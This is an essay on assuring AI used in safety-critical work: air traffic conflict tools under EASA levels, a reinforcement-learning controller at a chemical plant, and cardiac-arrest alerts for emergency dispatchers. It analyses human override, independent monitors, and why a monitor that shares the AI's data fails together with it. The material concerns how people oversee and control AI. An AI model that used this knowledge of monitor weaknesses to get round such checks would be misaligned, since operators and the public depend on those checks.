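EASA deals with this through the assurance level. For now, it will accept a model trained on labelled examples only if no part of the AI component falls into the two strictest assurance levels for air traffic software. Companies cannot argue for a lower level for individual parts of that component. A conflict tool would therefore be ruled out if its failure were serious enough to require one of those two levels, even if the tool only gave advice.

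EASA may relax this. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the proposed Issue 03, the assurance level could be reduced by one for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, unless a failure would be catastrophic. The argument for the change is that a rule based only on failures can keep out a tool that would prevent more accidents than it causes. But someone would have to measure the benefit first, and aviation accidents are so rare that the evidence would have to come mostly from simulators and near misses.

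### One conflict at three levels

At *Level 1B*, the AI detects the conflict and recommends sending one aircraft down to 34,000 feet. The controller checks the recommendation, decides and speaks to the pilot. The main new hazard is a recommendation that solves one conflict and creates another, for instance because the AI has missed a third aircraft at 34,000 feet. The controller may also stop looking for conflicts that the AI has not flagged. Two requirements address these hazards:

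> The display marks every aircraft the AI took into account. In simulator trials at peak traffic, controllers reject at least nine of ten recommendations that overlook an aircraft, accept at least nine of ten sound ones, and find at least nine of ten conflicts the AI missed.

At *Level 2B*, the AI can choose the descent and send it to the pilot as a text message. It tells the controller, who can stop it but is also looking after other aircraft. The controller and the AI can now give the same pilot contradictory instructions, or each can assume the other is handling an aircraft. The controller also has to notice a bad instruction while attending to other traffic.

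> The screen shows whether the controller or the AI is responsible for each aircraft. When the controller takes an aircraft back, the software cancels any unsent instructions to it and lists those the pilot has already received.

At *Level 3A*, the AI keeps all the aircraft in the area apart, and the controller steps in after an alert. The worst hazard is that the AI fails without detecting the failure, so no alert sounds. If an alert does sound, the controller has to make sense of perhaps 20 aircraft in a few minutes, with skills that may have faded. Waller lists the risk of de-skilling among EASA's ethics objectives.

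Carvell and colleagues describe a principle from basic training that would help at this level. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. An AI that did the same would give the person more time to take over.

> A separate monitor, with its own radar data, raises the alert. If the AI stops at any moment, all aircraft stay safely apart for at least ten minutes without new instructions. In unannounced simulator trials, controllers take over within five minutes.

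The figures in these requirements are illustrative. Ten minutes might be impossible in crowded airspace, and the area would then be unsuitable for Level 3A.

### What controllers did with AI in simulators

The closest published test of a Level 2 arrangement involved only four controllers. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports on CODA, a digital assistant from a European research project. It predicts the traffic and the controller's mental state, then proposes handing some flights to an AI. The controllers tried it in Madrid in March 2025, in realistic simulations where traffic built up gradually, eased off after a busy period or peaked suddenly. In one setting, they had to approve each handover. In another, the system assigned flights to the AI automatically and the controllers could take them back.

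The researchers estimated workload, vigilance, fatigue and stress from physiological signals such as brain activity. They also used questionnaires on trust and situational awareness, and logs of what the aircraft did. Bonelli reports better vigilance and situational awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak traffic.

Mental workload did not change significantly, even though the AI had taken over flights. Bonelli attributes this partly to the controllers still learning the system and partly to their having to monitor the AI's aircraft. They would still have to monitor those aircraft after learning the system. The system also predicted stress and vigilance less accurately than workload and fatigue, which matters if it uses all four to decide when to hand over flights. The improvements are only encouraging signs, because there were four participants and Bonelli's presentation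 includes no effect sizes.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two AI agents control simulated traffic and commented aloud on what they saw. One agent, Hawk, follows rules based on interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for the most efficient plans for many aircraft at once. The display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to a decision, which is similar to the Level 1B requirement above.

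These marks helped controllers find mistakes. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it, but only at 12 knots, or one mile every five minutes. The controllers concluded that Hawk was overcautious. They also couldn't understand why it kept steering another aircraft that could have gone back to its own route. Falcon also displayed its complete plans, which the controllers appreciated, though they found them "a lot to interpret".

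Controllers did not always trust an agent they understood. They grew more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, and they could distrust behaviour that was safe and easy to follow if it fell short of their own professional standards. Procter and Rouncefield (2025) argue in *Trustworthy AI* that controllers will need training in the strengths and weaknesses of such agents, and explanations that connect an agent's behaviour to the circumstances.

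The study gives good reasons to display the relevant aircraft, but its findings are preliminary. The controllers were only watching and had time to talk, so the study doesn't show whether they would catch a bad instruction while handling their own traffic. Neither agent relies on machine learning, so both would fall outside Issue 02. Accepting a bad instruction from Hawk would be as dangerous as accepting one from a learned model, which is a good argument for the wider scope of Issue 03.

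Carvell and colleagues test the same agents with exercises from the course for new British controllers. An agent can practise on about 30 scenarios. It then controls three unseen half-hour simulations, and instructors grade its safety, controlling, planning and coordination. This is much closer to real work than most academic tests. But the instructors don't grade communication and human factors, the skills a Level 2B partner would need most, so an agent could pass and still be hard to work with.

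A trial at ENAC (2025), France's civil aviation university, comes closer to the crossing example. In March 2025, ENAC and Airbus used real-time simulations to test a digital assistant for resolving conflicts. ENAC announced the trial while it was under way, so the announcement contains no results.

### One level for a changing role

CODA is awkward to grade because its role changes during a shift. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes. In the first, CODA monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm it. In the third, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. Traffic, the number of tasks and the controller's readiness determine the mode.

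In EASA's scheme, the first mode resembles Level 1A and the third is close to 2B. EASA gives each system one fixed level, the highest it can reach. The level determines what the company must prove before approval, and the concept of operations describes how tasks move back and forth during use. Fixing the level is reasonable because, if it changed with the mode, a supplier could point to the quiet hours when its tool only informs and ask for lighter requirements.

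But a single level barely describes the change from one mode to another, which is hazardous in itself. CODA does more when the controller is busiest and has the least time to notice. If traffic hovers around a threshold, the system could switch back and forth every few minutes. Veyrié and colleagues recognise this danger and want stable triggers and a display that always shows who has which task. They also reserve separation and conflict resolution for the controller and describe CODA as an early exploration rather than a mature Level 2B system.

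That boundary is hard to maintain. For technical reasons, the prototype in Madrid gave the AI whole flights instead of single tasks. Bonelli gives the example of an aircraft that passes through without affecting any other traffic. Such a flight is a sensible choice for the AI until a storm pushes another aircraft into its path. The AI then has to return the flight early enough for the controller to understand the situation and act. If it does so three minutes before the aircraft get too close, and a descent takes 90 seconds to arrange and complete, the controller has only 90 seconds to understand a flight that the AI had been handling.

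A company can test this in a simulator by handing over flights at the worst moments, then pausing to ask the controller who is responsible for each aircraft. The test belongs in the task analysis whatever the tool's level.

### Overriding the AI in the seconds left

Suppose the Level 2B tool has sent one of the airliners down to 34,000 feet, where a third aircraft is approaching head-on, 21 miles away. The two aircraft are closing at 16 miles a minute, so in one minute they will be 5 miles apart.

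The controller takes 15 seconds to notice the instruction and 15 more to see what is wrong with it. Telling the pilot to stop and hearing the reply takes 20 seconds, and the pilot takes another 10 to react. By the end of that minute, the airliner has descended more than 800 feet. It is now less than 200 feet above the other aircraft, which it will meet in about 19 seconds. Airliners carry a separate collision avoidance system for such emergencies, but a design should not depend on it.

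An override works better before the instruction goes out. If the software displays each instruction for 40 seconds before sending it, the controller can spend 30 seconds noticing and understanding it, then cancel it with a click. In the original conflict, this delay would use 40 of the 180 seconds available, leaving the AI 140 to find a remedy. The company should base the delay on trials at peak traffic, since a controller talking to another pilot may need much longer than 30 seconds.

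Some conflicts will leave no time for any delay. EASA's definition of Level 2 requires that the user can intervene in every decision or action of the AI. If the controller has an override button but no time to use it, the tool doesn't meet that condition, and the company should treat it as Level 3.

EASA accepts much of this criticism. It told the aviation authorities at the September conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested they ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. According to mefby, the proposed Issue 03 includes another approach for Level 3, *delegated oversight*, in which an independent system does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do.

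Such a system could react within a second, but it is useful only if it is independent of the AI. If it takes its aircraft positions from the AI's filtered data, it will miss the same third aircraft. For the conflict tool, the overseer could be software of the kind that already warns controllers of conflicts. It could check each of the AI's instructions against unfiltered radar data and block the descent before the pilot received it.

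## A chemical plant run by a learning controller

Chemical plants have long had separate equipment that shuts the process down when a pressure or temperature crosses a limit, whatever the control system is doing. The air traffic conflict tool would need the same kind of safeguard. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, such equipment now backs up a learned controller that has operated two valves on a distillation column since January 2022. Nobody approves the controller's commands, so the operators are "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

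### Two valves every 15 minutes

The column separates butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at almost the same temperature. It runs on steam and on waste heat from other parts of the plant. The supply of waste heat varies, and rain or a change in the raw material can upset the column. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady to protect product quality, while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam.

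Conventional automation could not do this. A *PID controller*, the standard type in process plants, adjusts a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. *Advanced process control* uses a mathematical model to set the targets for these controllers. Yokogawa, which built the AI, published a customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, in which plant staff recall trying and failing to automate the two valves. Operators therefore adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

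Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error guided by a score, the *reward*, that its designers define. Trial and error on a real column would be dangerous, so the algorithm practised on a simulator. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that about 30 trials were enough.

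A hazard analysis has to cover the reward and the simulator as well as the finished controller. A reward based only on level and waste heat would give an AI no reason to avoid high pressure. If sensors never stick in the simulator, the AI gets no practice at handling a stuck sensor.

Most industrial AI detects anomalies or advises people, and some sets targets for conventional controllers. This AI sets the valve positions directly, as one of its inventors explains in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022). A bad output therefore reaches the valve unless a separate limit blocks it.

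### From simulator to routine use

The project began in August 2020. Engineers compared the AI's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and, if they accepted it, typed the settings into the control system.

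During those months, operators approved or refused the AI's recommendations, but only as a test. This is a good use of human approval, because the operators were looking for faults in a new system and knew the review would end. It also gave the company a record of which recommendations experienced operators refused. But such a trial can miss rare faults, and nobody checked individual commands after it ended.

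The AI then took over the valves. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the AI ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, longer than the 30-day minimum the companies had aimed for. The run ended because of planned maintenance. No operator had to take over, and all of the product met its specification.

The plant's owner, JSR, sold its synthetic rubber business that April, and it became ENEOS Materials. After nearly a year of further operation, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control and ran stably through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura said that the AI had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

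All these results come from the two companies. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference, and Hasegawa's article is a supplier's account of its own product. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) subsidised the project, but no independent evaluation appears to have been published. The companies are in a good position to know whether the column ran and how much steam it used, but an outsider would need the logs to find out how often the limits blocked a command or how often an alarm sounded.

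Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the model changed. The customer story describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a shutdown. If the customer story is right, the 35-day run and the later record come from different versions, so the 35-day run is weaker evidence about the controller in use today.

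Even four years without a dangerous command are limited evidence about rare failures. If dangerous commands occurred at random, averaging 0.75 a year, a plant would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in four years. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 a year with the same confidence would take 30 years without a dangerous command on one column, or three years on ten similar columns. A new version of the model would restart the count, unless the company could show that the change didn't matter.

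### What is left for the operators

Operators still monitor the column and can stop the AI. Yokogawa compares this with the monitoring that conventional controllers need. But a PID controller follows a formula that an engineer can work through, whereas plant staff say this AI sometimes moves the valves in ways people would never think of.

During the 35-day run, operators called a colleague's mobile phone several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because its unfamiliar actions made them nervous. Staff now say they are comfortable with it and have even learned from it. Both reactions are reasonable, but neither helps an operator tell a clever action from a dangerous one. A better rule would let operators stop the AI without a phone call when the column reaches a defined state, such as a level more than 5% from its target.

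The AI took over a frequent but brief task. METI's published case collection gives the project's expected saving as about 70 person-days a year, or 33,600 minutes at eight hours a day. An adjustment every 15 minutes comes to about 35,000 a year, so each one took roughly a minute. The plant still needs somebody in the control room, so the steam saving is the more important benefit.

In those minutes, an operator also had to look at the column and predict how it would respond, about 96 times a day. Losing this routine makes the out-of-the-loop problem more likely, which an estimate of labour saved would not show.

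Plant staff describe the fallback as returning the control system to normal operation. But for these two valves, normal operation meant adjusting them by hand, because conventional automation had failed. The fallback therefore depends on someone who can still do this, perhaps after several years without practice.

### The layers that protect a plant

At Yokkaichi, fixed rules limit what the AI can do, and the plant kept its existing alarms, automatic shutdowns and other safety equipment. In Sakura's words, the AI was "never the only safety barrier". Process engineers arrange such barriers in layers, so that if one fails, the next can still stop an accident.

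Suppose another company installs a similar controller on a column of its own. A bad command sends in too much heat, and the pressure starts to rise. Four layers come into play:

1. *Basic control* keeps the process near its targets. The AI belongs to this layer, so here it is the source of the trouble.
2. *Alarm and operator response.* An alarm sounds, and an operator stops the AI and cuts the heat.
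3. *Automatic shutdown.* At a higher pressure, a separate sensor and logic unit close a separate valve on the heat supply.
4. *Relief device.* If the pressure keeps rising, a spring-loaded valve opens and vents the gas to a safe place.

For the shutdown layer, engineers state how reliable each function must be as a *safety integrity level* (SIL). The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels. For functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, each level is a range for the average chance of failure when the function is needed:

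| Level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve. If a company connects a logic unit suitable for SIL 2 to a valve that sticks one time in 20, the function is SIL 1 at best.

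### How reliable the shutdown must be

Suppose the AI gives a dangerous command once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond in time in one case out of ten, a figure that would come from human reliability analysis. The relief valve fails one time in 100. Without an automatic shutdown, the column would rupture 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once every 10,000 years.

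The company's target is 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. The shutdown function has to provide the remaining tenfold reduction, so it may fail at most one time in ten. This is the border of SIL 1, the easiest level to reach.

Now suppose the alarm depends on the same AI. The supplier may have replaced the old alarms with AI alerts to reduce false alarms, or the alarm may use pressure readings filtered by the AI's software. The fault that causes the bad command can then keep the alarm silent too. The company can no longer count on the operator, so the rupture rate without a shutdown becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, making the gap a hundredfold.

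The calculation is just as sensitive to the rate of bad commands. The table compares the assumed rate with the 0.75 a year that four clean years can barely rule out:

| Dangerous commands a year | Does the alarm depend on the AI? | Ruptures a year without a shutdown | The shutdown may fail at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 0.0001 | 1 time in 10 |
| 0.1 | Yes | 0.001 | 1 time in 100 |
| 0.75 | No | 0.00075 | 1 time in 75 |
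| 0.75 | Yes | 0.0075 | 1 time in 750 |

The last row needs a SIL 2 function. The second row is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so a careful company would choose SIL 2 there too.

Whether the gap is tenfold or hundredfold affects how often the company must test the shutdown valve. Suppose the valve sticks once in 20 years on average, and only a test reveals it. If the company tests it every four years, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for two years on average, so the valve is stuck about 10% of the time. To get this down to 1%, the company would have to test it about every five months, even if the rest of the function were perfect. A test may require stopping the column, so a seemingly minor choice about alarms could be expensive.

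These figures don't show that manual control was safer. If one in 100,000 manual adjustments were dangerous, 35,000 adjustments a year would produce 0.35 dangerous commands, more than three times the rate assumed for the AI. Yokogawa's claim that its system reduces human errors is plausible. A fair comparison would also need to include how well operators respond to alarms. If years of watching the AI raised their failure rate from 0.1 to 0.3, a tenfold gap would become a thirtyfold one.

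### Faults that pass through several layers

This multiplication, like the one for the nuclear plant, assumes that failures are independent. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) argues that engineers should treat AI as a source of dependent failures. The alarm that fails with the AI is one example, but others are harder to see because they involve equipment with no AI in it.

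Engineers often size a relief valve for a single failure, such as one control valve stuck open. Plant staff at Yokkaichi say that a person cannot operate two valves at once but the AI can, which is one reason it performs well. On the imagined column, a bad command could open the heating valve and close an outlet at the same moment. The relief valve might then open as designed but be too small. The company should recalculate the relief valve's required size before giving an AI control of both the heating valve and the outlet.

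Using a second AI to monitor the controller can give operators another system to depend on. METI's case collection describes an AI monitoring system that the Yokkaichi project built to show the state of the process, and a plan for another AI to judge the controller's effects in real time. Such tools could help operators understand what the controller is doing. But if both AIs read the same faulty level sensor, the monitor will probably show the column as normal. Yokkaichi kept its conventional alarms, so it did not rely on such a monitor.

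For the imagined column, the analysis leads to three requirements, with illustrative numbers:

> *Limits.* Software outside the AI blocks any command that would open the heating valve beyond a fixed position or move it by more than 5% in a minute. Engineers test this software with 1,000 bad commands, including some that move both valves at once.

> The high-pressure alarm has its own sensor and uses none of the AI's output. It still sounds when engineers switch off the AI or feed the AI false readings.

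> *Takeover.* Any operator may stop the AI without asking permission. In at least nine of ten unannounced drills, operators stop it and cut the heat within five minutes of the alarm. They then hold the level by hand within 5% of its target for an hour.

The takeover drill tests the 0.1 in the calculation. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take 29 drills without a failure, or more if any failed. A plant could run that many in a year or two if every shift took part.

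### When AI is part of the safety function

So far the AI has been outside the safety equipment. International standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed the wider question in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It sorts AI by its role:

- AI that forms part of a safety function while the plant is running. The report separates AI that can make the function's decisions automatically from AI that cannot, such as a diagnostic aid.
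- AI that engineers use only to develop a safety function, with the same distinction.
- AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.
- AI outside the safety function that cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two and limited what the AI can do.

A controller like the one at Yokkaichi fits the third role. Each dangerous command it gives makes a shutdown necessary, but it doesn't decide when to shut down the plant. If a company let the same AI trigger the shutdown, it would also have the first role, and one fault could cause the emergency and prevent the shutdown.

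The report also distinguishes between technology that engineers can assure with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology that they cannot yet assure. A small fixed model and a large language model could fall into different categories even if they had the same role. TR 5469 offers guidance but no requirements, so ISO and IEC began work on a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, to supply them.

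*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Braband and Schäbe of Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, explains how the first role would affect the failure allowance for a SIL. Many AI models are statistical and sometimes wrong, so part of the allowance has to cover the AI's own errors. For example, if a function may fail one time in 100 and half of that is allotted to the sensor and valve, the AI could miss no more than one dangerous state in 200. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600 varied, realistic tests without a miss. Few plants have recorded that many real emergencies, so most of the tests would have to come from a simulator, and the result would depend on how accurate the simulator is.

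The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, do not allow machine learning components to carry SIL 2 or higher. In the imagined column, a learned model could perhaps fill the tenfold gap but not one of more than a hundredfold. The dependent alarm would therefore bring the function to the limit of what the guidelines permit.

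The guidelines also distinguish two kinds of protection around an AI. An *external safety mechanism* checks the AI's output and blocks or corrects it by fixed logic, as the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi do. An *independent safety system*, such as an automatic shutdown, keeps the equipment safe whatever the AI does. A plant needs both because a limit on valve movements would block an extreme command but could allow a series of small ones that slowly overfill the column. A shutdown based on the column's actual level would stop the overfilling.

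Two of the people behind the Yokkaichi project, one from each company, had served on a committee that drafted METI's guidelines on AI reliability in plants. Their involvement probably made the guidelines more practical, but it also means the project is not an independent test of them.

### The debate over firm limits

CISA and its partners set different limits. They advise against using language models for safety decisions and urge limits on active AI control without a human in the loop. They warn that problems under such control "can escalate before operators become aware of them", and they ask operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control.

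*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing from a working group convened by the International Society of Automation (ISA), though it is not an official ISA position. It supports research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, the US grid reliability body. The briefing proposes a "bright line" that would prohibit generative AI, which includes language models, from acting autonomously in the most critical systems. A person, the "command broker", would have to make each decision. The briefing accepts autonomous machine learning in the same systems, even in advanced safety equipment.

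| Source | A learned controller like Yokkaichi's | A learned model that decides when to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | Discouraged without a person in the loop, but not prohibited | Almost certainly not, if it is a language model |
| ISA briefing | Acceptable | Acceptable, unless it is generative |
| Japanese guidelines | Acceptable after a reliability assessment | Up to SIL 1 |

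According to the briefing, engineers can test machine learning because it can be deterministic, while a generative model may respond differently to the same input. This difference is real, and the outputs differ too. The Yokkaichi controller produces settings for two valves, which fixed rules can limit, while a language model can produce almost anything. But a deterministic model that responds wrongly to a certain pattern of temperatures will do so every time, and engineers can't test every pattern. The briefing also mentions algorithms that learn and adjust during use, which would make earlier test results less reliable.

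The bright line would not have prevented the failure in one of the briefing's own fictional cases, because the AI wasn't generative and a person made the decision. In that case, a machine learning forecast overstates how much power a charging station can safely draw. The operator follows it, and the power line feeding the station overloads and disconnects. The briefing's remedy is to check the decision against live data from the grid. The imagined column needs the same kind of independent check.

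Many members of the working group came from companies that sell control systems, including ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric. These companies have an interest in a line that permits machine learning products, though this doesn't make the group's argument wrong.

Defenders of bounded autonomy would limit what the AI can do instead of prohibiting a type of model. Valiaveedu proposes a "Guardian Angel", a parallel system with fixed rules that takes over when the risk rises. Engineers can then concentrate their strictest testing on the simpler system and let the AI optimise within its bounds. Yokkaichi is evidence that a company can run a plant this way for years.

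Fixed rules protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw, and choosing when to take over is itself a safety decision. Commercial pressure can also weaken the limits. An AI that saves steam by operating close to a limit may trigger it often, and each interruption gives managers a reason to loosen it.

Firm rules resist such pressure better than a calculation does, because an optimistic manager can change an assumed failure rate from 0.1 to 0.01 without breaking any rule. They make most sense for the shutdown layer, where the evidence needed to trust a learned model is hardest to collect. In the basic control layer, a ban would also have ruled out the AI controller at Yokkaichi, which saved a large amount of steam and had no reported safety problem. In that layer, the company can calculate how much protection the AI needs and test whether the plant has it.

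Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger test of bounded autonomy, in which several coordinated AI agents were controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, alongside the plant's existing safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and needed far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

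The agents all use the same algorithm, so an analyst should not treat their failures as independent. If one sensor gives several agents a false reading, each may respond sensibly to that reading, but together they may push the process towards a limit. Engineers can test this in the simulator by giving all the agents the same false reading and recording which layer stops them.

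## Emergency calls: does an AI alert help the dispatcher?

When an AI monitoring an emergency call detects a possible cardiac arrest, it can only display an alert on the dispatcher's screen, so the patient benefits only if the alert changes what the dispatcher does. There is no backup like the automatic shutdown that can protect a chemical plant while its operators are still working out what went wrong.

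In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and a bystander who starts chest compressions at once can keep the patient alive until an ambulance arrives. Callers often don't realise what they are seeing, and a dying person's gasps can sound like breathing. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) reports that dispatchers fail to identify about a quarter of arrests outside hospital. The researchers ran a model on recordings of emergency calls in Copenhagen, and it did better than the dispatchers, according to *machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, a summary on HealthManagement.org. The study covered 108,607 calls, 918 of them about an arrest, and the model typically took 44 seconds to recognise an arrest, compared with 54 for dispatchers.

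Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tried the same model on live calls, where it was about as accurate as before:

| | Dispatchers, recordings | Model, recordings | Dispatchers, live calls | Model, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 72.5% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
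| Suspected arrests that were real | 33.0% | 20.9% | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The live study was a randomised trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, software randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other, the software recorded the alert but did not show it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

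The analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a fall in recognition of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 7. Recognition took 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers started coaching callers in chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it.

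### Why a better model changed so little

Dispatchers had little room to improve in the trial. They recognised 77.5% of all cardiac arrests, but about 92% of those in the trial, all of which the model had flagged. The comparison is rough because the trial excluded some kinds of call, but it suggests that the model mostly flags arrests that dispatchers would recognise anyway. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, recognition would have risen by at most 9.5 points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a real but modest benefit.

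The calls the model misses may also be hard for people. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, cite a later Danish analysis of the model's errors, which found that common causes of missed arrests were misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing and language barriers. A caller who says that the patient is breathing normally will mislead the dispatcher too. The model and the dispatcher both rely on the caller, much as the grid operator and the recommender both relied on a frozen meter.

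Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. Arrests made up only 0.7% of calls, and more than four in five alerts were false. False alarms outnumbered real ones for the generators too. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool also gave no explanation for its predictions. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds later, compared with 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared for those who did not see it. Those who saw it had probably carried on with their questions until they were satisfied.

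Obeying every alert might still have been the better policy. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that it would have caught the 54 arrests that dispatchers missed across both groups, but would have required 1,519 extra emergency responses. That is 2.7% more ambulances, or about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many ambulances and physicians are free, which a dispatcher can't easily judge during a call. The service's managers could have decided this in advance. Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have trained dispatchers more, and want a model with fewer false alerts.

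The trial did not assess some hazards. The researchers excluded calls with false alerts from the main analysis, so the trial doesn't show how those alerts affected the people on the line. The model was also down for a quarter of all calls because its servers were too small, and dispatchers could not tell when. This was harmless in the trial because nobody was meant to rely on the tool, but in everyday use a dispatcher might be reassured by a blank screen when the model was not running.

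### Four tasks in one call

An emergency call involves four critical tasks. *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework* describes how Copenhagen divides them between people and equipment.

| Task | How Copenhagen does it | What the alert changes |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the caller | The phone sends its position, and the dispatcher still asks for it | Nothing |
| Recognise the emergency | A medical dispatcher questions the caller | It shows that the model suspects an arrest |
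| Send help | The medical dispatcher judges the urgency, and a technical dispatcher sends the vehicles | The full response may leave sooner |
| Coach the caller | The medical dispatcher explains what to do, sometimes with a video link | Coaching may start sooner |

The alert directly affects only recognition. If it fails to appear, the dispatcher is no worse off than without the system, unless they have learned over years of alerts to wait for one. In that case the caller may get no coaching and a slower ambulance. A false alert can take an ambulance and a physician away from somebody else, and may lead a bystander to start compressions on a patient whose heart is beating.

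The trial's figures suggest that recognition was the wrong task to address first. In the group without alerts, dispatchers missed 32 arrests, but they recognised about three times as many, roughly 96, without starting to coach the caller. Some of those callers may have been unable to help, but only 8 of the 336 could not reach the patient. *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) also reports that dispatchers in the Danish capital region alerted nearby volunteers in only 57% of eligible cases.

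Mapping the tasks before the project would have raised the question of whether prompting dispatchers to start coaching might save more people than prompting them to suspect an arrest. Fredman and Byrsell report in *From manual routines to life-saving automation* that Sweden's emergency call operator has worked on a different part of the problem by automating repetitive manual steps in dispatch. They work for a supplier and for the operator, so their paper describes the idea more than it provides evidence for it.

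### A Swedish trial with a better result

Few researchers have followed up on the Copenhagen trial. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in emergency medical dispatch for the period from January 2021 to August 2026, and only two were randomised trials. Eleven developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of those eleven tested it on independent data from elsewhere. Speech recognition and language models have improved greatly since 2019, so the Copenhagen model's accuracy is out of date. There is much less new evidence about what dispatchers do with such a tool.

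In the other trial, from Sweden, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*) studied situations in which one ambulance became free while several patients with less urgent problems were waiting. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of the situations, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher's choice counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs were later found to be the worst, or tied for worst.

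Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The result is fragile. The trial stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500, and Spangler and colleagues say a different random seed in their treatment of missing data could make the difference statistically insignificant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

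Even so, the tool changed what dispatchers did. They chose the patient with the highest predicted risk 81% of the time when they could see the scores, compared with 54% when they couldn't. The difference in task probably explains much of the contrast with Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they needed it, about a decision they found hard. One of the patients was going to get the ambulance anyway, so following the advice didn't require an extra one.

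### How often people follow bad advice

The Copenhagen dispatchers relied on the tool too little. Researchers who study automation have worried more about people relying on a tool too much, which they call *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Without an aid, they responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered. With an aid that announced most of these events, they responded to only 59% of the ones it missed. Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of decision aids, mainly medical ones, in a 2012 review and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

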